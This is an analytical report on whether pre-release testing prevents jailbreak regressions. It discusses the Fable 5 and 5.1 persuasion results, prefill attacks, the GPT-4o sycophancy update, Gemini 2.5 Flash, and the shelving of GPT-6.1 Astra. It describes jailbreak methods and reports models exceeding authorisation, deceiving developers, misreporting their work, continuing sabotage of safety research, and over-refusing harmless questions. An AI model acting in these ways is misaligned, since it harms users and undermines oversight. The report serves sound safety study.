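Defenders of the testing explanation can reasonably say they would expect this. Testing can't remove every jailbreak, but it can remove the broad ones that are easy to find, so those that remain are narrower or take more skill and money to discover. The leaderboard's cost estimates are consistent with this, as they are far higher for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol than for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

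The three cases only partly support the idea that more heavily tested models hold up better after launch. Amazon's bypass was narrow but apparently easy to find. The UK institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 were broad, and experts found them quickly. Only V4-Pro had a known jailbreak that was broad, public and usable by almost anyone.

There are also too few cases to rule out coincidence. If testing made no difference, the least tested of three models would still be the weakest one time in three. The top two of the four models on the leaderboard came from the companies that describe extensive testing, but two models picked at random would take those places one time in six.

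The amount of testing is also hard to separate from everything else a careful company does. A company that cares about misuse will probably spend more on both testing and defences. Anthropic and OpenAI could build on more than a year of work on their defences, and their models' better results may be due mainly to that work.

Differences in how much attention models get from attackers could also hide a real benefit of testing. Developers test a model most heavily when they think it is dangerous, and a famous, dangerous model also attracts the most attackers. Suppose a heavily tested model has 5 weaknesses left, a lightly tested one has 20, and each weakness takes 2,000 hours to find on average. If outsiders spend 10,000 hours on the first model because it is better known, and only 500 on the second, the search formula used earlier predicts that they will find about five weaknesses in the first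 and about four in the second. The heavily tested model would look slightly worse, even though it started with only a quarter as many weaknesses.

Comparing a safeguard before and after testing avoids most of these problems. OpenAI's changes stopped the best attack its automated search had found, and Anthropic trained its classifiers on attacks its automated red team had generated. In both cases testing directly improved the defences, at least against the attacks it found. A company that stopped testing earlier would have had fewer of these attacks to learn from.

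The gap between 5.4 per cent for Fable 5 and 56.6 per cent for Opus 4.8 is harder to interpret, because Anthropic changed more than the amount of testing. It set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so a jailbreak that got slightly past the boundary would reach only low-risk tasks. This limits what a jailbreak can reach even if testers never find it. If a developer relaxes the boundary to please its users, it can lose some of this protection however long it tests the model.

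## How much of a regression comes from models answering more?

Developers often relax their safeguards on purpose, because strict ones also block harmless requests. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a journalist describes asking Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after its launch. The question triggered the safeguards, and a weaker model took over. Users blocked this way complain or use a competitor's product, so developers have a strong reason to let their models answer more.

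When a model answers more requests, some of the extra answers will be harmful, so the attack success rate may rise even if the developer tested the model thoroughly. The developer meant the model to answer more, and longer testing would mainly have measured the increase in harmful answers more precisely.

A developer can get a model to refuse fewer harmless requests in two ways. It can train a classifier to tell harmless requests from harmful ones more accurately, which need not help attackers. Or it can permit things that it used to forbid, in which case testers who still score answers by the old rules will count some permitted answers as successful attacks.

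### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic changed

In February 2025 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. McKay, in *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, describes the new version as explicitly embracing intellectual freedom. It let models discuss controversial topics but kept restrictions against concrete harm. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, notes that OpenAI replaced a rule against promoting, facilitating or engaging in illegal activity with a rule against actively breaking the law. OpenAI also loosened its rules on sexual content.

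OpenAI loosened refusals again in March 2026 with GPT-5.3 Instant (Tarre, 2026: *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.3 Instant with fewer refusals*). According to OpenAI, users had complained that GPT-5.2 Instant refused questions it could have answered safely, or sounded preachy when it did answer. GPT-5.2 Instant also did worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's own jailbreak test. A model can evidently refuse too many harmless requests and still be easier to jailbreak than the one before it.

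Google trained its Gemini 2.5 models to refuse fewer harmless requests, and 2.5 Flash then broke Google's rules more often than 2.0 Flash in the company's standard tests.

Anthropic has described its reasons in the most detail. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it explains that it deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because developing a more precise classifier would have taken further research and delayed the launch by weeks or months.

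After the launch, Anthropic rewrote the rules that its biology classifier learns from, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and requests that could serve either research or weapons. On 7 August 2026 it announced that Fable 5 now sent about 85 per cent fewer biology conversations to a weaker model. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

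This was a change to a model that people were already using. If it made some attacks easier, an outsider could have found Fable 5 more vulnerable in late August than in July, and no test before the June launch would have measured the difference.

Anthropic loosened its cybersecurity safeguards when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. *Made with Fable 5.1* tells users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to expect about 60 per cent fewer interruptions per session. Part of the reduction comes from a policy change that lets the model search source code for security flaws, which Anthropic sees as mainly useful to defenders. The model still may not write exploits or search for flaws in compiled programs, whose source code attackers often lack.

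Anthropic's new policy changes what counts as a jailbreak. When Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1, the model identified known flaws in code and sometimes wrote inputs that demonstrated them. Anthropic did not count these answers as breaches because its policy now permits both. A tester who applied Fable 5's stricter rules could have reported the same answers as a regression.

### Separating more answers from more harmful answers

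A model that returns nothing can't give a harmful answer. The attack success rate is therefore the product of two numbers:

attack success rate = answer rate × share of answers that are harmful

Suppose a model called Alder answers 50 of 100 attacks, and 10 per cent of its answers are harmful. Its attack success rate is 5 per cent. Its successor, Birch, answers 80 of the 100 attacks, and 10 per cent of its answers are also harmful, so its rate is 8 per cent. Attackers succeed more often against Birch only because it answers more often. But if Birch still answered 50 attacks and 16 per cent of its answers were harmful, its rate would also be 8 per cent, and the increase would come entirely from the larger share of harmful answers. The attack success rate alone doesn't show which of these changes caused the increase.

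### The study of Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence published enough detail to make this calculation for three Anthropic models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* uses 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud, cyberattacks, hate speech and child safety. An open-weight model with its refusals removed wrote the attacks, and Franco sent them to the Claude models through an API. The attacker could see only the models' text replies.

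Franco ran two families of attack on all three models. In adaptive search, the attacker tries several versions of a request, reads the responses, drops the unpromising versions and develops the others. In one-shot persuasion, the attacker rewords the request only once to make it seem more acceptable, for example as a question from a researcher. Each model faced 15,652 attempts, one from each family for every request.

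A scoring program first picked out the answers that looked harmful. Five AI judges then read each one, and Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four judged the answer harmful. An earlier version of the study used three judges and required two to agree, but one of them rated 99 to 100 per cent of the answers it saw as harmful. The stricter panel lowered the measured success rate of adaptive search against Opus 4.8 from 11.5 to 8.5 per cent.

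| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks: success rate | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Both attacks: answer rate | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Adaptive search: success rate | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Adaptive search: harmful share of answers | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| One-shot persuasion: success rate | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| One-shot persuasion: harmful share of answers | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

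The overall success rate tripled from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 also did worse than Opus 4.8, but Opus 4.8 would be the weakest of the three if only one or two of the five judges had to agree. Fable 5 did best at every threshold. Lenient judging doesn't explain the regression, because Fable 5.1's rate was 2.2 times Fable 5's when one judge was enough and rose to 5 times when all five had to agree.

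### How much of the rise came from answering more

Dividing the success rate by the harmful share gives the answer rate for each kind of attack. The answer rate rose from 51.5 per cent for Fable 5 to 72.5 per cent for Fable 5.1 under adaptive search, and from 60.9 to 80.3 per cent under persuasion.

Fable 5.1 answered 72.5 per cent of adaptive search attacks. If 9.74 per cent of those answers had been harmful, as with Fable 5, the attack success rate would have been 7.06 per cent. That is 2.04 points above Fable 5's 5.02 per cent, so the change in answer rate alone would account for 55 per cent of the full 3.73-point rise.

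The result is different if the harmful share changes first. With Fable 5's answer rate and Fable 5.1's harmful share, the success rate would have been 6.22 per cent. Raising the answer rate then adds the remaining 2.53 points, or 68 per cent of the rise. Neither order is more correct, so answering more accounts for 55 to 68 per cent of the rise under adaptive search.

By the same calculation, answering more accounts for only 2 to 26 per cent of the rise in persuasion's success rate. Fable 5.1's higher answer rate would have raised the success rate from 0.42 to 0.55 per cent if the harmful share of answers had stayed at Fable 5's level. The actual rate was 7.63 per cent, because that share rose almost fourteenfold. For the two attacks together, answering more accounts for roughly 20 to 40 per cent of the rise.

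The regression under adaptive search therefore comes largely from models answering more, but the regression under persuasion mostly does not. Franco reaches the same conclusion and calls only the persuasion result a genuine regression in robustness.

Fable 5's earlier advantage over Opus 4.8 under adaptive search came almost entirely from answering less often. The search's success rate fell from 8.52 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 5.02 per cent for Fable 5, and the lower answer rate accounts for 91 to 94 per cent of that fall. When Fable 5 did answer, its answers were harmful about as often as those of Opus 4.8. Much of the protection that Fable 5.1 lost under adaptive search had therefore come from Fable 5 answering less often, which also left more harmless questions unanswered.

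### Where persuasion worked

The persuasion attacks succeeded mainly in areas where a professional might plausibly ask about something harmful. Their success rate rose from 0.5 to 15.7 per cent for criminal and economic requests, and from 0.6 to 11.3 per cent for ethical and social ones, such as insults and hate speech. Across both kinds of attack, attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded most often in psychological manipulation (45.6 per cent) and white-collar crime (31.7 per cent), out of 55 subcategories.

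In cybersecurity, persuasion succeeded in none of the attempts on Fable 5 and 1.2 per cent of those on Fable 5.1. The success rate of adaptive search rose from 0.6 to 1.1 per cent. Both models resisted these attacks far better than Opus 4.8, against which persuasion succeeded 7.0 per cent of the time and adaptive search 11.4 per cent.

The child safety results show why testing with one kind of attack is not enough. Adaptive search's success rate fell from 10.2 per cent on Fable 5 to 5.5 per cent on Fable 5.1, which Franco treats as evidence that targeted fixes work. But persuasion went from 1 success to 34, a rate of 4.6 per cent, so the combined rate for both attacks hardly changed, from 5.15 to 5.02 per cent.

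### What counts as an answer

The split depends on what caused the blank responses in Franco's study. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a classifier blocks a developer's request before the model has written anything, the developer's software receives an empty answer marked as a refusal. Documentation for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, shows the same empty answer for Fable 5. Many of the blank responses may therefore have come from classifiers. They could also have other causes, because Anthropic says the model's own refusals carry the same mark, and Franco's figures do not separate the two.

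If most of the blanks came from classifiers, the rise in the answer rate reflects looser classifiers rather than a change in what Anthropic trained the model to refuse. A written refusal such as "I can't help with that" is not blank, so it counts as a harmless answer. If Anthropic had trained Fable 5.1 to write fewer such refusals, the harmful share of answers would rise, and the model would appear less resistant to attack.

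There is some evidence against that explanation. When Anthropic tested the models without classifiers or special instructions, Fable 5 refused 0.01 per cent of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, and Fable 5.1 refused none. Fable 5 itself therefore had almost no unnecessary refusals left to remove, at least on plain requests like those in the test. The unnecessary refusals that annoyed its users came mostly from the classifiers.

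The calculation also assumes that the attacks only Fable 5.1 answered were about as likely to succeed as the rest. Those attacks may have been much more dangerous, because a classifier is supposed to block the worst requests. Franco describes the persuasion gap as a difference among prompts that all the models answered, but the published rates match a calculation that uses each model's own set of answered prompts.

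If Fable 5.1 answered everything that Fable 5 answered, and did so equally safely, the whole rise under persuasion would have come from the additional 19.4 per cent of attempts that it answered. About 37 per cent of those additional answers would have to be harmful, more than 50 times the share among Fable 5's answers. This seems unlikely, but it is possible if the classifiers had been stopping exactly the attacks that would have worked. Comparing the models only on requests that both answered would show whether this happened.

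The subjects on which persuasion succeeded make this less likely. Anthropic announced looser classifiers for biology and cybersecurity, but cybersecurity accounts for only 9 of Fable 5.1's 597 failures under persuasion. Most of the others concerned subjects such as fraud, insults and manipulation. Anthropic also has a classifier category for other harms, and an unannounced change to it could have contributed.

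The blanks also make Fable 5 look different from the product most people use. Anthropic says the automatic switch to an Opus model works by default only in Claude's own apps, and developers have to set it up in their own software. An attacker using the app might therefore have received an answer from the weaker Opus model where Franco recorded a blank.

### A different attacker for Fable 5.1

The study's most serious limitation is that Franco changed the attacking model between rounds. Qwen3-32B attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and the newer Qwen3.8-27B attacked Fable 5.1. If the newer attacker writes more persuasive requests, Fable 5.1 would look weaker than Fable 5 even if the two were equally robust.

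Franco gives three reasons to doubt that a stronger attacker explains the whole gap. The two attackers are similar in size and come from the same family. A stronger attacker should not have made Fable 5.1 look safer on child safety under adaptive search, and it should have raised the success rate by a similar factor for both kinds of attack.

The last argument is weaker than Franco presents it. The study's discussion of limitations puts the gap under adaptive search at "exactly zero" once blank answers are excluded, but its table of results gives 9.74 and 12.07 per cent, a rise of about a quarter. The attacker's skill may also matter more in one-shot persuasion, because a poor writer can't try again as they can in adaptive search.

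It would still be surprising if replacing one Qwen model with a similar one raised the share of answers that were harmful almost fourteenfold. Franco thinks the direction of the change is defensible but its size is uncertain. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but nobody has done this yet.

The scoring also changed. In the adaptive search on Fable 5.1, the attacking model did the first round of scoring, whereas a separate model did it in the other comparisons. The five judges saw only the answers this first scorer flagged, so they could reject false alarms but could not recover harmful answers it missed. The true rates are probably somewhat higher than the published ones for all three models, and the number of missed answers may differ between them.

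Nobody has checked a large sample of the judges' decisions by hand. Franco read a small sample of the successful persuasion attacks on Fable 5.1. About a fifth of the answers began like refusals or warnings, so at first the judges seemed to have scored them wrongly. Many of these answers then supplied what the attacker had asked for. One called the request emotional abuse, then listed manipulation tactics as things "to recognise". A person or program that read only the first lines would have scored such answers as safe.

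### What Anthropic's own tests found

Anthropic reports several tests of Fable 5.1's refusals in its system card. The first used plain harmful requests in seven languages. Anthropic ran this test on the final version of the model, so later training can't explain any difference from the released product. It also ran the test without the classifiers, so the results can't reflect looser classifiers either.

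Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67 per cent of these requests, compared with 96.94 per cent for Fable 5. The share of harmful responses therefore rose from 3.06 to 5.33 per cent, an increase of about three-quarters. The rate of unnecessary refusals fell by only 0.01 percentage points, so if Anthropic had intended the model itself to answer more, it gained very little in exchange for the increase in harmful responses.

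The most common failure resembles the one Franco found. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give closely related practical details. In one case it declined to name a drug dose but explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic says its grading was deliberately strict and that many of these answers discouraged drug use. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, the company's previous release, came from questions about illegal drugs, while Franco's largest increases were in other subjects.

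In the Claude app, Anthropic's instructions to the model before each conversation removed nearly all the difference. With them, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.53 per cent of the same requests and Fable 5 to 99.54 per cent. Unnecessary refusals also fell, from 0.59 to 0.34 per cent. The instructions might have stopped many of Franco's attacks too, but Anthropic tested them only with plain requests, so the results don't show how well they work against persuasion. Outside developers who build on the model have to write their own instructions.

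Anthropic also tested longer conversations in which another AI model played a user and gradually steered the discussion towards something harmful. Without the app's instructions, Fable 5.1 performed similarly to Mythos 5 overall, but worse on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. The company's reviewers noticed that Fable 5.1 seemed "somewhat more susceptible" than Mythos 5 to framings that make a harmful request look legitimate. For example, it was slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when the user called this an academic or historical exercise.

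Franco's persuasion attacks exploit this weakness, so Anthropic had already reported at launch that it had grown, though it called the change modest and gave no attack success rate for one-shot persuasion. Its finding doesn't depend on Franco's attacker, judges or blank answers, so it is good evidence that the model itself became easier to persuade, but it can't confirm that the change was as large as Franco measured.

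The card's dedicated jailbreak tests are about cybersecurity, and Fable 5.1 did well on them. When Anthropic reran its automated attacker on both models with a revised set of tasks, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

Outside testers had little more success. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and did not get a complete working exploit from the model alone. The firm reported 11 possible jailbreaks, but in one the model had only found and patched a flaw, which the rules allow. In the other ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into pieces that were each permitted. Four of those ten sessions ended in a working exploit, always with the help of a second, weaker model. Another firm, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that could be used as a weapon. Gray Swan's attacker also asked 200 harmful or potentially harmful questions in conversation and got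 useful information on only two.

Franco also found that Fable 5.1 had stayed strong in cybersecurity. The large increases were in fraud, manipulation and abusive speech, which the dedicated jailbreak tests did not cover. The choice of subjects and attacks therefore explains the gap in Anthropic's testing better than a lack of time does. Researchers had published the persuasion method in 2024, and Franco's automated campaign took only days. By the formula used earlier, detecting a rise from 0.42 to 7.63 per cent takes only about 110 attempts on each model.

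## Are weaknesses missed by testing, or found and released anyway?

Anthropic noticed before releasing Fable 5.1 that the model was somewhat easier to persuade. More testing could have measured the weakness better, but would have made the model safer only if Anthropic had acted on the result.

A weakness can reach the public because the developer has no test for it. Managers may also launch a model even though testers noticed something wrong, or the developer may measure the weakness, judge it acceptable and publish the result.

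The value of longer testing depends on how often the developer fixes the weaknesses that testers find. In the earlier example, five experts had a 9.5 per cent chance of finding a difficult weakness in one week and a 93 per cent chance in 26 weeks. If the developer fixes 90 per cent of the weaknesses they find, the longer schedule lowers the chance of releasing this one from 91 to 17 per cent. If it fixes only 20 per cent, the chance falls from 98 to 81 per cent.

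### GPT-4o in April 2025: no test, and a warning overruled

After withdrawing its sycophantic April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI published a full post-mortem that included the warning it had overruled. That makes the case useful here, although it was not a jailbreak.

OpenAI described several checks it ran before such an update. Staff tested the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Experts inside the company talked to it in what they called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also had some tests for deception and false statements, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. Finally, it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users.

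The expert testers who sensed something was off did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had not turned any of this work into a release test. OpenAI later described its decision to launch as "the wrong call".

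The lack of a sycophancy test made the testers' warning easier to overrule. Managers had to weigh a vague impression against favourable numbers, and a score might have given the testers numerical evidence for their concern.

The user trial was badly suited to catching this fault. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI says can favour agreeable answers, and the trial used the same kind of ratings to judge the result. A longer trial would probably have measured more precisely how much users liked the flattery, without exposing it as a fault.

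OpenAI does not mention a deadline among the causes. More time could have helped, but only if the testers had used it to work out what felt wrong and the managers had been willing to wait. OpenAI reversed the update quickly. It changed the model's standing instructions two days after completing the rollout, and on the Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A company that can undo a release this easily may accept more risk at launch than one that publishes a model's weights.

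OpenAI would probably have taken a jailbreak more seriously, because its tests for malicious use could already block a launch. After the episode, it promised that deception, unreliability and personality problems could also block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement.

OpenAI's account does point to one way testing could miss a jailbreak regression. The company reserved red teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new product features, but it made five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year. Standard safety evaluations might have been the only check on a routine update that weakened the model's refusals.

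### Gemini 2.5 Flash: worse scores, published by Google

Google measured a decline in the safety of Gemini 2.5 Flash and released the model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) compares two versions of the model with their predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The figures below are changes in percentage points. In the first three rows, a positive number means the newer model broke Google's rules more often.

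| Automated test | April 2025 preview | General release |
|---|---|---|
| Violations on text prompts | +4.1 | +8.7 |
| Violations on image prompts | +9.6 | +12.9 |
| Violations across several languages | −0.49 | +1.55 |
| Following instructions while remaining safe | +30.1 | +33.5 |

Google explains, as in its technical report, that it wanted fewer needless refusals and that its reviewers found most of the flagged answers harmless or mild. It adds in the card that the real violations came mainly from explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, mostly for creative work such as historical fiction.

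Evaluators outside the team that built Gemini 2.5 Flash ran their own tests, using prompts hidden from that team. They found the model similar to 2.0 Flash on content safety, including child safety. This supports Google's view that the automated scores exaggerate the problem, although Google DeepMind gives no figures for these tests. No one outside Google appears to have checked the flagged answers.

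These results show that Google knew its model had become more permissive. They don't show that the model became easier to jailbreak, because the figures exclude red teaming. Lack of time is a poor explanation, since the scores got worse over the roughly two months between the preview and the updated model card for the general release. Google either preferred the more permissive model or believed its reviewers over its automated test.

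The disclosure was also easy to overlook, because the higher violation rates appear only in the card's table of results. In the passage on known safety limitations, Google describes the main ones as problems of tone, such as sounding "preachy".

Later Flash models reversed some of the rise in violations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports 3.1 points fewer violations on text and 2.3 points fewer on images than Gemini 2.5 Flash. These drops equal about a third of the rise on text and less than a fifth on images, but the comparison is only approximate because Google revises its tests between cards.

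### Fable 5: a known weakness to prefill attacks

In a prefill attack, the attacker supplies text that the model treats as its own words. The more powerful version supplies the start of the model's next reply, and the model continues from there. One of the jailbreaks of DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked this way. Since Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic has blocked most outside users from doing this.

In a weaker form of the attack, the attacker invents complete earlier replies, so the model appears to have already been cooperating. Anthropic tested this form before launch and disclosed in its system card that the new model was "somewhat more vulnerable" to prefill attacks than other recent Claude models. It ran the test on Mythos 5, the version of the model with fewer safeguards.

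The evidence came from a broad automated audit in which AI investigators held about 2,900 sessions with each model. The investigators could insert false replies into the sessions, and another AI model scored the resulting behaviour. Mythos 5 was about as susceptible to these false replies as the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, and more susceptible than Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

The UK AI Security Institute found a similar tendency in a different setting. It gave models a false record in which they appeared to have begun sabotaging AI safety research, then let them continue. An early version of Mythos 5 continued the sabotage 14 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for Mythos Preview and 1 per cent for Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 did not sabotage anything when it had no such record to continue. The institute warned that models may never encounter this situation in real use.

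Anthropic judged the weakness neither entirely new nor actively dangerous, and Fable 5's safeguards gave it some reason to do so. In a smaller audit with the classifiers switched on, Fable 5 was less open to misuse overall than Opus 4.8, and more than half of the conversations fell back to an Opus model. This argument would have been much weaker if Anthropic had released the model without classifiers.

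Anthropic may even have expected the weakness. It asked Mythos Preview to compare a draft of the findings with the company's internal discussions. The review lists prefill among the regressions. According to the review, staff had anticipated some of the regressions as likely consequences of decisions to improve the model in other ways, but it doesn't identify which ones. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable, but an AI model's summary of private discussions is modest evidence.

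Another pair of results in the card looks more clearly like a trade-off. As a coding agent without additional safeguards, Mythos 5 refused 90.25 per cent of malicious requests, down from 95.24 per cent for Opus 4.8. It helped with 99.64 per cent of legitimate but sensitive requests, up from 94.84 per cent. Both changes are about five percentage points, although helping with a malicious request can do far more harm than refusing a legitimate one.

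Anthropic acted on some of its findings without delaying the model. Its tests showed worse responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm, so it changed the instructions the model receives in the Claude app and left retraining for later releases. The new instructions largely dealt with the problem in the app, but software that other companies build on the model doesn't automatically include them.

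Developers have disclosed jailbreak regressions in the same way, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2 Instant. The company could therefore have expected a jailbreak of that model even if it surprised the public.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a result that stopped a launch

Test results sometimes do change a release. On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

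The decision was based on tests of whether the model did only what the user had authorised and whether it accurately reported what it had done, not on jailbreak tests. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on both.

OpenAI gave up its planned launch month, so keeping to a schedule doesn't always take priority. The timing was awkward. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that the announcement came a day before OpenAI's DevDay event and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models.

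The case is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would handle a jailbreak. A developer can often block a particular jailbreak by adjusting a classifier, as OpenAI did repeatedly before releasing GPT-5.6. A tendency to deceive or to exceed instructions is harder to filter out, because it can appear in ordinary work without an attacker. OpenAI planned to keep the same base model and correct the behaviour in later versions.

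OpenAI also had unusual reasons for caution. Its agents had attacked outside organisations in a series of incidents, and a month earlier the company had said it was slowing the development and release of new models because of security and alignment concerns (statement reported in Dupré (2026), *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*). Its behaviour in September 2026 may therefore be weak evidence of how it weighed findings in 2024 or 2025.

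A comparison with the previous model can also set too low a standard. OpenAI had described the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But on the day of the cancellation, when GPT-6 Astra was already available to the public, the UK AI Security Institute published simulations in which the model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it created fake identities to deceive developers. The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

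### How a launch date can affect the decision

A fixed launch date can do harm even if testers have enough time. As the date approaches, a delay becomes harder to accept because the company has booked an event, promised the product to customers or fears that a rival will release first. Managers may then want stronger evidence of a problem before they agree to wait. Short testing makes this worse because testers find problems late and have little time to confirm them. The reported pressure around GPT-4o's 2024 launch, when staff heard that the date could not change, would fit this pattern.

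A fixed launch date's effect on decisions matters most for weaknesses that are easy to find. Suppose testers are almost certain to find a weakness whether the schedule is long or short. If managers act on 90 per cent of findings when the date is flexible and 50 per cent when it is fixed, the fixed date raises the chance of releasing the weakness from 10 to 50 per cent. The hours spent testing would not explain this difference.

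Jackson argues that these incentives are a reason not to leave release decisions to companies. OpenAI may have chosen well, but Google, SpaceXAI and Meta are behind in the race and have a strong motive to ignore similar warnings. Jackson wants governments to assess new models and decide whether companies may release them.

The documented cases give this argument little direct support, and none of the three companies mentions a deadline. OpenAI blames its measurements and its own judgement for the GPT-4o update. Google's scores worsened while it had time to work on the model. Anthropic cites the severity of the prefill weakness to explain why it released Fable 5.

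Companies wrote all of these accounts, though, and have little reason to admit that they released a model to meet a launch date. They are also more likely to publish a weakness they can defend than a serious warning that managers ignored. OpenAI explained its decision on GPT-4o only after the model's flattery had become obvious to users. If a company overrules its testers and nothing goes visibly wrong, the public may never find out, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence that such decisions are rare.

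### When is it reasonable to release a known weakness?

The argument for allowing disclosed trade-offs is that refusals also do some harm, as when a model turns away a novelist, a nurse or a security engineer. A company that waited for perfect scores would never release anything, and a small rise in mild violations can be acceptable in exchange for a much more useful model. If the company publishes the figures, customers can add their own filters and outsiders can test whether the violations are as mild as claimed.

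Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, takes a stricter view in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. He says nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and he sees no reason to hold an AI agent to a different standard. The comparison fits GPT-6.1 Astra, whose faults could affect any user. It fits Gemini 2.5 Flash less well if Google's reviewers were right that users had usually asked for the suggestive or hateful text.

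More development work may also avoid some trade-offs between helpfulness and safety. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* reports 1.35 points fewer violations on text than Gemini 3.5 Flash and 5.45 points fewer across several languages, while unjustified refusals stayed low. Google may not have been able to do this in 2025, but the result weakens any claim that a more helpful model has to break more rules. If developers needed more time to make such improvements, launching earlier did make models less safe, even though more testing would not have prevented that.

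Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, welcomed OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but told the Science Media Centre that outsiders need a way to determine how companies make such choices. Barez also warned that training a model to pass the test it failed may not fix the underlying problem.

These judgements would be easier to check if companies set a limit before seeing the results. Google's card gives the increase in violations but doesn't say how large an increase would have made the company hold back Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without that threshold, Google can accept a rise of 8.7 points for the same reason it accepted 4.1, and nobody outside the company can tell what increase would have been too large.
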